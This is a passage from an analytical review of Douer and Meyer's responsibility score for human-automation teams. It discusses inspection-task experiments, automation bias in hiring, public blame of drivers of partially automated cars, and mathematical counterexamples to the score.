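The second experiment tested a less obvious prediction, that a weak inspector should take a much larger share if an excellent aid has the wrong threshold. Thirty students, all with a d′ of 1, used two aids, each with a d′ of 2.3. One aid had a criterion of 1, which suited the payoffs. The other had a criterion of 0.03, as if its designer would accept almost any number of false alarms to avoid missing a defect. It showed red for 99.6% of defective items but also for 65% of intact ones. Its red light was right only about half the time, while its green light was right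 99% of the time.

| Experiment | Human d′ | Aid d′ | Aid's criterion | Theoretical share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1 | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.03 | 73% | 85% |

In both experiments the shares moved in the predicted direction, but in the first they moved less than predicted. Replacing the weak aid with the strong one lowered the students' share by 28 points on average, compared with a predicted drop of 48 or 49. Students with the higher d′ had a share 11 points above the others, but the predicted difference was 26 or 27.

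The second experiment confirmed the prediction about thresholds, but perhaps for a different reason than the one in the model. The aid with the low criterion misclassified about 39% of all items, compared with 13% for the other. Students could also have produced a large rise in their share of responsibility by following an aid less when they saw it make more mistakes, without working out how reliable each colour was. The way they treated the green light suggests that many did something like this.

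### How a correlation of 0.98 can hide an error of 34 points

The theoretical and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions, and Douer and Meyer conclude that the model can both prescribe and predict behaviour. However, the prediction is off by 34 points in one condition and by 31 points in the repeat of that condition.

A correlation measures how close the points are to some straight line, and it doesn't matter which line. Perfect predictions would fall on the line where measured and theoretical shares are equal. These six fall near a different one:

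measured share ≈ 37 + 0.58 × theoretical share

On this line, a theoretical share of 12% corresponds to a measured share of about 44%, while a theoretical share of 87% corresponds to a measured share close to 87%. The predictions are off by 17 percentage points on average. The correlation was also calculated from six group means, which leave out the variation between individuals, and two of those means come from the same condition.

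The line also fits the 2022 experiment fairly well. It gives 44% for the strong aid and 77% for the weak one, and Douer and Meyer measured 49% and 81%. Someone running the same task again could therefore use the line to correct the theoretical scores, but it would be reckless to assume that the same two constants hold in a control room.

Douer and Meyer say in the abstract of the published version (2021) that a bias existed only when people with poor abilities used a far better system. The error was largest in that case, but the good inspectors with the strong aid also exceeded their theoretical share by 13 points, and the weak inspectors with the low-criterion aid exceeded theirs by 12. With 30 people in each condition, chance is unlikely to explain either result.

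### Where the extra share came from

People can end up with too large a share of responsibility because they use their own evidence erratically or give the aid too little weight. To separate these causes, Douer and Meyer compared two further measures with their best possible values. The first is the gap between the cutoffs a person uses after a red light and after a green one, which grows as the person gives the light more weight. The second is effective sensitivity, the d′ of the final decisions, which measures how well the person and the aid together separated defective items from intact ones.

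| Condition | Best cutoff gap | Actual gap | Best effective d′ | Actual effective d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak human, weak aid | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Weak human, strong aid | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Strong human, weak aid | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Strong human, strong aid | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Weak human, strong aid (repeat) | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Weak human, strong aid, criterion 0.03 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

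The weak inspectors with the strong aid reached an effective sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. On average, students with the strong aid in the 2022 experiment caught about 78% of the defects and rejected about 17% of the intact items. The light alone would have caught 87% and rejected 13%.

The students' cutoffs can account for nearly all of the excess. A rational inspector would have put them at about −1.95 after red and +1.95 after green, but the students in the second experiment put them at about −1 and +1, so the light influenced them only about half as much as it should have. Someone who applied the students' cutoffs with perfect consistency would have a score of 47% and an effective sensitivity of 2.1. These are very close to the values Douer and Meyer measured, so erratic use of the rectangles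 need not have contributed much.

The good inspectors with the weak aid had almost the right share, 85% instead of 87%, and the right cutoff gap. Even so, their effective sensitivity was 2.1, below the 2.3 they should have been able to reach without any aid. A share that matches the theory therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions. Judging height by eye may have caused the loss, because it adds errors beyond those from the overlap between the distributions, which sets the best d′ anyone could reach. Douer and Meyer never tested the students without an aid, so the size of this loss is unknown. If the weak inspectors' true d′ was also below 1, a rational person in their place would have had a share even lower than 12%.

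### Alarms and silence

The cutoff gap combines compliance and reliance. Compliance is the response to an alarm, here a greater readiness to reject after a red light. Reliance is the response to the absence of an alarm, here a greater readiness to accept after a green light. Either can go wrong without the other. For example, a nurse who runs to every alarm but keeps checking the patient while the monitor is quiet shows high compliance and low reliance.

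In the second experiment, the best cutoff without an aid is 0, so the distance of each cutoff from 0 measures how far the students followed that colour:

| Aid | After red: best | After red: actual | After green: best | After green: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | −1.95 | −1 | +1.95 | +1 |
| Criterion 0.03 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +4.6 | +0.6 |

With the well-matched aid, the students under-complied and under-relied by the same amount. With the other aid, they responded almost correctly to the unreliable red light but made their large mistake after the green one. A cutoff of +0.6 would lead an inspector to reject about one in seven intact items after a green light, when the best policy was to accept nearly every item.

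The false alarms seem to have impaired the students' response to the green light, rather than their response to alarms as one might expect. This is partly understandable, because a green light appeared in only about one trial in five, so each student saw roughly 20 of them, including the practice block. That is too few to tell a light that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

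This aid also looks worse when judged by the cutoff gap, which was 4.3 short of the best one, compared with 1.9 for the well-matched aid. Yet the excess in the human share was 12 points, compared with 31. Douer and Meyer explain that the gap doesn't reflect how often each colour appears, while entropy does. Students saw red in about 80% of trials, and in those trials they were nearly right. A further reason is that hardly any rectangles are long enough for the difference between a cutoff of +3 and one of +4.6 to matter.

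Douer and Meyer consider this an advantage of their score over the older measure. Their score is a better summary, but an analyst who saw only the 12-point excess wouldn't know that the green light was the problem, and would need the two cutoffs to decide what to fix.

### Why people hold back

Douer and Meyer attribute the excess mainly to weak inspectors' overconfidence in their own ability relative to the aid's. The cutoffs show that these inspectors gave the aid too little weight, but not why. Another experiment from the same laboratory tested the explanation directly.

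In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) gave 80 students a similar quality-control task, with bars of varying length. Half of the items were faulty, and all errors carried the same penalty. Unlike the other experiments, this one included a block without any aid, in which the students averaged a d′ of 1.79. Half of them then worked with a strong aid (d′ = 2.6) and half with a weak one (d′ = 1.05). All received feedback during training, but only half of each group still received it during the 200 decisions that counted.

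Without continued feedback, the students with the strong aid reached an effective sensitivity of 2.0, not reliably better than they had managed alone. Feedback raised it to 2.48, still below the aid's own 2.6. Wiczorek and Meyer measured compliance and reliance as shifts from each student's unaided cutoff. The best shifts were about 1.2 in each direction. The students without feedback shifted by 0.8 after red and 0.6 after green, and those with feedback by 1.1 and 1.2. If they had applied these average cutoffs consistently, their share of responsibility would have been about 49% without feedback and 32% with it, compared with about 30% for a rational person. Lapses would have raised the students' real shares somewhat.

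Feedback alone can't be the answer, however, because Douer and Meyer gave feedback after every decision and still found an excess of more than 30 points. In Meyer's experiments with Douer and his experiment with Wiczorek, students who had feedback and a strong aid moved their cutoffs by about one standard deviation each way. That was nearly enough for people with a d′ of 1.79, but only half of what people with a d′ of 1 needed. Perhaps people are reluctant to disregard their own eyes almost completely, as the weakest inspectors would have had to do under the best policy. No experiment has tested this directly.

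The evidence for overconfidence was weak. Students who were more confident after the unaided block didn't follow the aid any less, although those who trusted it more after training did rely on it more. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people think of the job as teamwork. If the task is theirs and the aid is there to assist, they may feel they ought to contribute, whether or not this improves the result. They cite earlier research on human advisers in which even novices took no more than 40% of the advice they were offered, while experts still took about 20% of the advice they got from novices.

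Students who used the weak aid had an effective sensitivity of 1.6, lower than they had reached alone. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that the students used it too much and should have ignored it. But if the aid's errors were unrelated to the students' own, overuse doesn't explain the drop well, because even a weaker aid then deserves some weight. The best shift in cutoff would have been about 0.5 in each direction, which would have raised sensitivity to about 2.0. The students shifted their cutoffs by between 0.2 and 0.6, which is close to the best shift. Tiredness after so many trials, or cutoffs that varied from one trial to the next, might explain the drop.

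### Too much contribution or too much obedience

Much of the research on automation concerns the reverse problem, automation bias, in which people accept a machine's advice without thinking. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) studied it in hiring. Ninety-three participants, nearly all students, chose the five best of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants and was presented as AI-based. For each job, the researchers had made the dashboard overrate two applicants and underrate one. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages, and they had at most ten minutes for each job.

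The software logged time, clicks and pages visited. Participants who looked at more of the individual pages picked more of the suitable applicants, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Checking may not have caused the better choices, since careful people may both check more and choose better. Checking alone also doesn't count as a contribution in the responsibility score, so someone who opens every page and then always accepts the dashboard's ranking has a score of 0.

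Researchers also count how often people follow wrong advice, which can make the same behaviour look like obedience. In the 2022 experiment, students with the strong aid rejected 62% of the intact items that it wrongly marked red, and accepted 70% of the defective ones that it wrongly marked green. A rational inspector, who couldn't know which classifications were wrong, would have made the same mistakes about 93% of the time. The students therefore followed the aid too little, although their errors on those trials alone look like automation bias. To show over-compliance, researchers need to compare how often people follow wrong advice with how often a rational person would have followed it.

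By this standard, operators in the inspection tasks over-contribute whenever the aid is clearly better than they are, and they do so most when they are weakest at the task. Wiczorek and Meyer report that most earlier studies of alarm systems also found that people used the aid too little. The reports of over-compliance that Kupfer and colleagues cite come mainly from aviation and medicine, where checking a recommendation can take time and effort. The difference may depend on how much effort it takes to use one's own evidence. In the inspection task, the rectangle is already on the screen, so ignoring it takes more discipline than using it. On the hiring dashboard, checking the ranking takes more work than accepting it. This would explain both patterns, but none of these experiments varied only the effort of checking.

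The laboratory also differed from most workplaces in ways that could matter. The participants were young, mostly Israeli engineering students, and their only task was to judge one rectangle at a time. The strong aid made an error on about one item in eight, and the screen showed each error immediately. At the dairy with the 30 milk containers, an operator would see about one false alert a month. An operator who has gone weeks without seeing the aid fail might follow it far more readily than these students did, or might have stopped checking altogether.

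Organisations often respond to automation bias by reminding people that the decision is theirs. Kupfer and colleagues gave one group this reminder, citing European data protection law, and added that they would have to explain their choices afterwards. Another group read that such systems make errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. The warning about errors led people to check more than a control group did. The reminder of responsibility led people to report feeling more responsible, but not to check more.

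## What operators and observers believe about responsibility

The hiring experiment suggests that people's sense of their responsibility can change while their behaviour stays the same. Douer and Meyer use the term "subjective responsibility" for how much people think they or someone else contributed. When they asked participants about it in the inspection experiments, the answers closely followed the measured scores. In workplaces and on the road, people's judgements are often much further from what the score would be.

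### What the students rated

After finishing with each aid, the students rated six statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). One was about how well the aid could tell intact items from faulty ones, and another was about how well the student could do so alone. Three were about the student's own contribution:

- I used the aid's indications to choose an action.
- I relied more on the aid's indications than on my own abilities.
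- The aid contributed little, and I could have done about as well without it.

Agreeing with either of the first two implies a small contribution, so Douer and Meyer reversed those scores before averaging all three. The sixth statement was that a human aided by this system "remains responsible for the classification process". It is about people in general, and is the only one of the six that mentions responsibility.

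| Condition | Measured share | Own contribution | Another person's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak human, weak aid | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Weak human, strong aid | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Strong human, weak aid | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Strong human, strong aid | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Weak human, strong aid (repeat) | 43% | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Weak human, strong aid, criterion 0.03 | 85% | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Across the six conditions, the students' ratings of their own contribution correlated at 0.94 with their measured share. Douer and Meyer conclude that students judged their contribution quite accurately. But a rating of 4 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage, so the correlation shows only that students knew when they were contributing more and when less.

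Douer and Meyer also rescaled the ratings and the measured shares to plot them together. In the second experiment the rescaled values were identical, which they take as further evidence of accuracy. But that experiment had only two conditions, and standardising any two different numbers in the usual way gives the same pair of values. The values were therefore bound to match if students gave the higher rating to the aid for which the measured human share was higher.

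The ratings correlate even more strongly with the theoretical share (0.98). The difference is suggestive, but six averages are too few to show that it is real. Students could see how good the aid was, which the theoretical share depends on heavily, although they had no way of knowing what a rational inspector would have contributed.

### Judging the aid instead of the contribution

Douer and Meyer tested this idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate variable. A better aid changes what students do, and what they do may then change how they rate their contribution. A better aid may also lower the rating directly, just by looking impressive. Expressed as shares of the total effect, their estimates are:

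| Route from the condition to the rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How good the aid seemed | 36% | 71% |
| What the student actually contributed | 20% | 21% |
| How good the student felt they were alone | 15% | 2% |
| None of these | 29% | 6% |

In both experiments, the impression of the aid had the largest influence of the three. The students' opinion of their own ability could have little effect in the second experiment, because everyone had a d′ of 1.

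The analysis probably understates the role of actual contribution, because random error in each student's measured share weakens its observed correlation with other variables. Students also rated the aid and their own contribution on the same questionnaire, and someone who has just agreed that the aid was good at its job is unlikely to say that they could have done as well without it.

The students' impressions of the aid could also mislead them. Both aids in the second experiment had a d′ of 2.3, but students rated the ability of the well-matched aid at 5.9 and that of the aid with the low criterion at 3.6. The lower rating is understandable because that aid gave many false alarms, but it doesn't reflect how reliable the aid's green light was.

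### An observer behind the operator

In the 2022 experiment, Douer and Meyer compared the views of people doing the task with those of people watching it. They randomly divided 60 engineering undergraduates into 30 pairs. In each pair, the actor did the inspection task while the observer sat behind and to the right, and could see the rectangles, the lights, the actor's choices and the results. The two weren't allowed to talk. All the actors had a d′ of 1 and used both the weak aid and the strong one, with half of the pairs starting with each. Afterwards, the actor and observer sat in different parts of the laboratory and answered the same questions about the actor.

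| | Weak aid | Strong aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured share | 81% | 49% | 32 points |
| Actors' rating of their contribution | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Observers' rating of the actors' contribution | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Observers noticed that the actors contributed less with the strong aid, but saw a smaller difference than the actors did. At the end, everyone compared how much the actor had relied on the two aids, on a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant far more reliance on the strong one. Actors averaged 6.2 and observers 5.0.

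Douer and Meyer take this to mean that the observers didn't sufficiently consider what the aid could do. But it isn't clear that the observers were wrong. The actors' choices matched the light in about 71% of cases with the weak aid and 85% with the strong one. The gap between their cutoffs, which shows how much weight they gave the light, rose only from 1.1 to 1.8, while the best policy would have raised it from 1.6 to 3.9. An observer who thought that the actor relied on the strong aid "slightly more" described this behaviour fairly well.

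Observers also had less information than actors. When an actor rejected a long rectangle after a red light, observers could not tell whether the light or the rectangle had determined the decision, while the actor had at least some idea. Unsure observers tend to give both aids ratings near the middle of the scale, which alone would shrink the difference between the two aids' ratings.

The observers did not hold the actors more responsible overall either. Their average rating across the two aids was 3.65, almost the same as the actors' 3.5. Douer and Meyer had predicted that observers would overrate the actors' responsibility mainly with the weak aid, because it led to so many errors. But the observers gave slightly lower ratings than the actors did with that aid, and higher ratings with the strong aid, when the actors were contributing least.

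The weak aid did seem to produce a bias in judgements of ability. Actors rated themselves 4.3 and the aid about 3.7, although the two were designed to be equally good. Observers who saw the weak aid first rated it 5.0 and the actor about 4.4, a difference that may be due to chance. Observers who had already seen the strong aid rated the weak one only 3.6. The actors' ratings of the weak aid hardly depended on which aid came first.

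Actors rated the strong aid well above themselves, yet they still followed it too little. This complicates the explanation that weak inspectors follow a good aid too little because they are overconfident, though these students may have underestimated how much better the aid was.

### Five opinions at the dairy

At the dairy with the 30 milk containers, the operator's theoretical share of responsibility was 0, because the best policy was to flush a container whenever the sensor reported it empty. Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five employees: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production-line worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. For each one, the employees rated whether the operator involved had acted properly and how responsible that operator was for the losses, from 0 to 100%.

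In the first story, an alert arrives on a busy morning and the operator flushes the container at once. The alert is false, and the dairy loses about 2,000 litres of milk, worth 10,000 shekels. The shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier but was away from the control room. The real operator assigned low responsibility to the operator in the story and thought the action was mostly correct, since the alerts are very reliable and many arrive every day. The other four thought the operator had acted wrongly and was fully or almost fully responsible.

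In the second story, a tired operator flushes a container that was filled some hours earlier, so the alert seems plausible. The loss is 2,000 shekels. The supervisor and the two managers held the operator only partly responsible, while the production worker still held the operator fully responsible. The managers may have been more lenient because the loss was smaller or because the alert was more believable. The story changes both, so it is unclear from their ratings which one mattered.

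In the third story, the operator doubts an alert and climbs up to check. The container is empty after all, and the delay costs 750 shekels. Most of the employees thought the operator had acted correctly, although the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker held the operator responsible for the loss.

The employees therefore approved of the operator who departed from the best policy and, in the first story, condemned the one who followed it. The quality manager said she always prefers to check when in doubt. By the study's figures, the 30 containers produce about 144 alerts a day, and an operator's memory contradicts about one in ten of them. Checking every contradicted alert would take about 14 trips up the ladder each day and cost roughly 10,800 shekels in lost production, while saving about 170 shekels' worth of milk and detergent.

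The supervisor's better argument about the first story was that the operator could have called him. A full container lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling is much more suspicious than most, and a phone call is far easier than climbing the ladder. The calculation leaves out both facts, because in it the operator has only an imperfect memory and a choice between flushing and climbing. The score of 0 describes well how the operator should treat alerts in general, but it doesn't prove that this operator did everything reasonable that morning.

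Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal because they come from one person in each job. The operator also had an obvious reason to defend another operator. They compare the results to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character or abilities while neglecting their circumstances. In their laboratory work, people had also tended to hold another person more responsible than themselves.

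A later version of the laboratory paper concludes instead that students rated themselves and others similarly. The students' raw ratings of another person were higher in all six conditions, by between 1 and 1.8 points, but rescaling removes the difference. Douer and Meyer had good reason to rescale, because the statements aren't equivalent. A student can say both "I mostly followed the light" and "a human remains responsible" without contradiction. For the same reason, these ratings can't show whether people judge others more harshly than themselves.

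### Drivers who had little chance to react

Studies of automated driving have larger samples. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people with driving licences for an online experiment. Each read one story about a car that drives itself without trouble for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. The driver had been paying attention in one of the five versions and distracted in the other four, briefly or for longer, by either the car's entertainment system or a wandering mind.

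Participants understood that distraction made it harder for drivers to take over. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower on a 100-point scale of awareness, and they rated less aware drivers as less able to avoid the crash. But a driver's perceived ability had almost no effect on how responsible they held the driver. When they rated a driver 10 points less able, their responsibility rating was less than 1 point lower, and even that difference could be due to chance. They rated the car's responsibility about 65 points below the driver's and the manufacturer's about 56 points below, and they didn't shift responsibility to either when the driver was less able to act.

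Distracted drivers received about 10 points more responsibility than attentive ones. If people were estimating how much control the driver had, distracted drivers should have received less. Their written explanations suggest they were considering the driver's duties and choices instead. Many wrote that the driver was supposed to supervise the car, had chosen to use it, or should have known from the manual what to expect. Only a few mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react, and they held the driver less responsible.

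Beckers and colleagues think this is unreasonable, because long periods of supervision make it hard for anyone to stay alert. Their participants may not have known that, since about 80% of them had never or rarely driven such a car and the stories didn't explain how automation affects attention.

People do make allowances for difficulty in other circumstances. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 participants read about drivers whose mistakes caused crashes, and they blamed the drivers less when the situation was complex than when it was simple. The two results are consistent if people excuse someone for failing at a hard task but not for failing to pay attention.

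The 2021 participants also blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes, so the human doesn't always get the blame. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) notes that other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people judge humans or machines more harshly.

*Not in Control, but Liable?* reports experiments in China and South Korea on an even more extreme case, in which a car injures a pedestrian while carrying someone who isn't controlling it. Participants held people in driverless cars more responsible than passengers in an ordinary taxi, whether those people owned the car or were customers in a robotaxi. The difference wasn't explained by a belief that people in driverless cars had more control over the driving.

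### A mistake about causes or a judgement about duty

People may assign so much responsibility to someone who had little influence because they overestimate how much that person contributed. Or they may understand the causes well enough but be judging whether the person did their duty, which the score doesn't measure.

Some evidence suggests that people misjudge causes. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an earlier experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave a robot more blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even if its autonomy hadn't directly contributed to the result. PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* (2023) reports a study of driving assistants in which participants insisted that an AI assistant was just a tool, yet held it partly responsible for what the driver did. They didn't divide responsibility this way when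 the tool had no AI. Under Douer and Meyer's formula, the driver's share of responsibility is the same for any two tools that have the same effect on the driver's choices, whatever technology they use.

Operators can also misjudge their own influence. According to *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (2022), people working with automation can feel more in control of an object merely because it responds to their actions in a way unrelated to the task. An interface that reacts to every click might therefore lead users to overestimate their contribution.

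The studies of blame, however, mostly suggest that blame depends on duty. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants. The studies described humans and machines that either broke or followed a norm while driving, practising medicine or making military decisions. Participants put more blame on those that broke the norm, and it made no difference whether the offender was human or machine. The explanations Beckers and colleagues collected also refer mainly to what the driver was supposed to do.

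In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI system more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. This could reflect either the supervisor's duty to watch the system or their influence over what it does, because someone with that duty usually also has more influence.

The wording of the question seems to make a large difference. When Douer and Meyer asked how much the actor had contributed, actors and observers differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The dairy employees rated how responsible the operator was "for the losses", and four of the five gave ratings near the maximum where the score was 0. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included causal, legal, moral and role responsibility. Neither of the last two questions is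 only about the person's share in the action, which is what the formula measures.

So the gap between the dairy's score of 0 and its managers' ratings doesn't prove that the managers were wrong about causes. Some of them may have been, but a manager could accept that operators should nearly always follow the sensor and still think that this one ought to have made a phone call. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask about contribution and blame separately, and vary a person's influence while keeping their duties the same. *Owning what one did not make* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for people who create things with AI. It makes the still untested prediction that those who feel they made more of the creative decisions will also feel more answerable for the result, even when their knowledge, duties and authority to release the work are equal.

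If people are judging duty, their judgements can still be unfair. Hardly anyone may be able to fulfil a duty to watch a self-driving car for hours without a lapse. An operator at the dairy could fulfil a duty to check every doubtful alert, but the checks would cost the company over 60 times what they save.

### Feedback for operators and managers

Douer and Meyer propose regularly telling operators and outside observers, such as managers, how well the human and the system perform. This information could include the system's precision (the proportion of its alarms that are correct) and its recall (the proportion of real problems it detects). They would also report the human's measured responsibility score, so that everyone can see how much the operator contributes.

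They haven't tested whether this would improve judgements of contribution, but their mediation results give some reason to expect it. If people judge contribution mainly by how good the aid seems, accurate figures about the aid should help. At the dairy, a manager who knew that only about one alert in 4,000 is false might better understand why the operator pressed the button.

The same information would probably change judgements about duty less. Participants in the driving experiment recognised that the distracted driver was less able to act, but still blamed the driver. Beckers and colleagues suggest training drivers better and informing the public about how automation affects them, but say it remains to be seen whether either would change whom people hold responsible.

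Showing operators their own score could also backfire. Douer and Meyer warn that people who correctly feel they contribute little may interfere more than they should or lose the motivation to act when they need to. An operator who sees a score of 12% could easily take it as criticism and start overruling the aid more often. Operators would need to see the theoretical share next to their own, with an explanation that a very good inspector in their place would also score 12%.

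## When the score misleads, and what other measures do instead

An operator could get the highest possible score by tossing a coin. Suppose the inspector in the imaginary factory rejects an item whenever the coin lands heads. Knowing the colour of the light then doesn't help predict the choice, so H(X|Y) equals H(X) and the score is 100%, even though half of the decisions are wrong. Under the payoffs in the experiments, this inspector would lose an average of 0.2 points per item, while one who followed the accurate light would earn 0.7.

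The inspector's score is 100% even though a coin could replace the inspector, whereas the operator in the windowless room, whom a wire could replace, scored 0. The 100% correctly reflects that the light had no part in the decisions, but the inspector's judgement had no part in them either.

### Inspectors who never look at the light

Now let the inspector put the coin away and judge the rectangles, but still ignore the light. The inspector and the aid both have a d′ of 2.3 and a criterion of 1, and 40% of the items are defective. Over 10,000 items the expected record is:

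| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 3,156 | 1,094 | 4,250 |
| Green light | 1,094 | 4,656 | 5,750 |
| Total | 4,250 | 5,750 | 10,000 |

The score is 77%, although the light had no influence. The inspector's choices match the light's colour on 78% of the items, while two unrelated judges who each rejected 42.5% of the items would match on only 51%. The inspector and the aid agree more often because they both respond to the same defects. So taping over the light gives a score of 100% only when the operator, like the one in the windowless room, has no other information about what the light responds to.

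The next table compares four inspectors who all ignore the accurate aid. The scores are new calculations using Douer and Meyer's formula, not figures they published.

| Inspector | Score | Wrong decisions in 10,000 | If the aid decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 100% | 5,000 | About 3,750 fewer errors |
| d′ = 1 | 94% | 3,085 | About 1,830 fewer errors |
| d′ = 2.3 | 77% | 1,250 | Same number of errors |
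| Never wrong | 55% | 0 | About 1,250 more errors |

Among inspectors who ignore the aid, the score falls as they get better at the job, so the inspector most valuable to the factory has the lowest score.

The formula gives the perfect inspector a share of 55%, and it gives a higher share to the inspector with a d′ of 2.3, who makes as many errors as the aid. The aid alone would have sorted most items correctly, so the 55% could perhaps reflect only what the aid could not have supplied. But on that reading the perfect inspector should have the higher share of the two.

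### Where the proof of Proposition 2 breaks

The perfect inspector is also a counterexample to the claim in the second half of Proposition 2 that the human share approaches 1 as the human becomes vastly more sensitive than the machine. Beside the accurate aid, a rational inspector's share is 12% with a d′ of 1, 47% with a d′ of 2.3 and 54% with a d′ of 4, and it approaches a limit of 55% as d′ increases further. The limit is 89% beside the weak aid, whose d′ is 1, and 36% beside an aid with a d′ of 3.

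Douer and Meyer start from the bounds on the combined sensitivity of the human and the machine. As R, the machine's d′ divided by the human's, shrinks to zero, the bounds meet at the human's own d′. Douer and Meyer correctly infer that a rational human will rely on their own evidence. They then conclude that the human's choice, X, is independent of the machine's classification, Y, which would make H(X|Y) equal to H(X) and the score equal to 1.

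This last step doesn't follow. If the human relies only on their own evidence, then X and Y are unrelated among defective items and unrelated among intact items. They are still related across all items, because both depend on whether the item is defective. Write T for the true state. A perfect inspector's choice is the same as T, so the score becomes

H(T|Y) / H(T) = 1 − I(T;Y) / H(T)

where I(T;Y) is the mutual information between the truth and the light. With the accurate aid this is 0.531/0.971, or 55%. The limit is the proportion of the uncertainty about the truth that the aid leaves unresolved, and it has nothing to do with whether anyone looks at the aid.

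The proposition holds if R shrinks because the machine gets worse, since a machine that guesses carries no information about T. But R alone doesn't show whether it shrank for this reason. For example, R is one tenth when the human has a d′ of 23 and the aid has a d′ of 2.3, and the score is 55%. R is also one tenth when the human has a d′ of 1 and the aid has a d′ of 0.1, but the score is then over 99%.

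Douer and Meyer's graphs don't show the problem because they only plot sensitivities up to 3. Within that range, a human can be more than three times as sensitive as the machine only if the machine's d′ is below 1. Douer and Meyer conclude from the graph that such humans are almost fully responsible. That is fair for the cases they plotted, since in their weapon example even a perfect operator would score 92% with an aid whose d′ is 1. But it would badly mislead someone who applied it to an expert working with a good machine.

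### One decision in a thousand

Suppose an alarm sounds in half of all cases, and the operator does what it indicates in 999 cases out of 1,000 and the opposite in the other one. H(X) is 1 bit and H(X|Y) is 0.011 bits, so the score is about 1%.

The score is 1% whether those reversals are the only thing preventing an explosion, are slips of the finger, or cause explosions. This is because entropy depends on how often things happen, not on their consequences.

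As in the dairy case, costs can change the theoretical score, but only by changing how often a rational operator departs from the aid. Once the frequencies are fixed, a reversal that saves five shekels counts the same as one that saves five million.

Such an operator is also easy to miss, because even a log of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no reversals.

### What Douer and Meyer could reply

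In these cases the formula correctly measures how far the final action depends, statistically, on the machine's variables. It doesn't measure the effect of removing or replacing the human, or how much is at stake. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, accurately describe the model as resting on how much of the outcome depends on "the variability introduced by the human". That variability can be high even when the human decides by tossing a coin.

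Douer and Meyer intend the score as an average over many future events, to help designers compare systems. This is a reasonable defence against someone who uses a score of 1% to judge what an operator did on a single night. It doesn't help with the inspectors who ignore the light, because their scores are already averages. And a designer choosing between two plants would presumably want to know that the operator in one of them prevents explosions.

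Another defence is their assumption that the combined system has no internal noise. This excludes the coin, but we can't tell from a log of lights and choices whether it is true. The assumption also fits poorly with their description of the first stage of work, where they allow that human senses and machine sensors may add noise to observations.

The theoretical scores also assume a rational operator, which rules out one who tosses a coin or ignores an aid as good as their own eyes. It does not rule out the 55% score, because a perfect inspector who ignores the light is still rational. The assumption does not apply to measured scores, which come from real operators. The students' scores alone did not show that they had underused the light, but their cutoffs did.

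### How close the decision was to going the other way

Before building their own measure, Douer and Meyer considered an existing one from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*. Chockler and Halpern start from the idea that something is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. They then find the smallest number of other things, N, that must change for the outcome to depend on it in this way. The degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1).

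Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any one supporter could have changed the result by switching, so N is 0 and each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all 11, five other people must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so N is 5 and each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

Suppose one item in the factory gets a red light and the inspector rejects it. The inspector makes the final decision, so changing that decision alone changes the result, and the inspector's responsibility is 1. If the inspector ignores the light, the light's responsibility is 0, which is the right answer for the case where Douer and Meyer's formula gives the human only 77%. If the inspector always follows the light, changing its colour would also have changed the result, so the light and the inspector both have a responsibility of 1. These numbers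 aren't shares and needn't add up to a fixed total.

If the factory instead rejected any item that either the inspector or the aid called defective, and both called an item defective, each would have a responsibility of 1/2, because the other's verdict would have to change before its own could affect the outcome.

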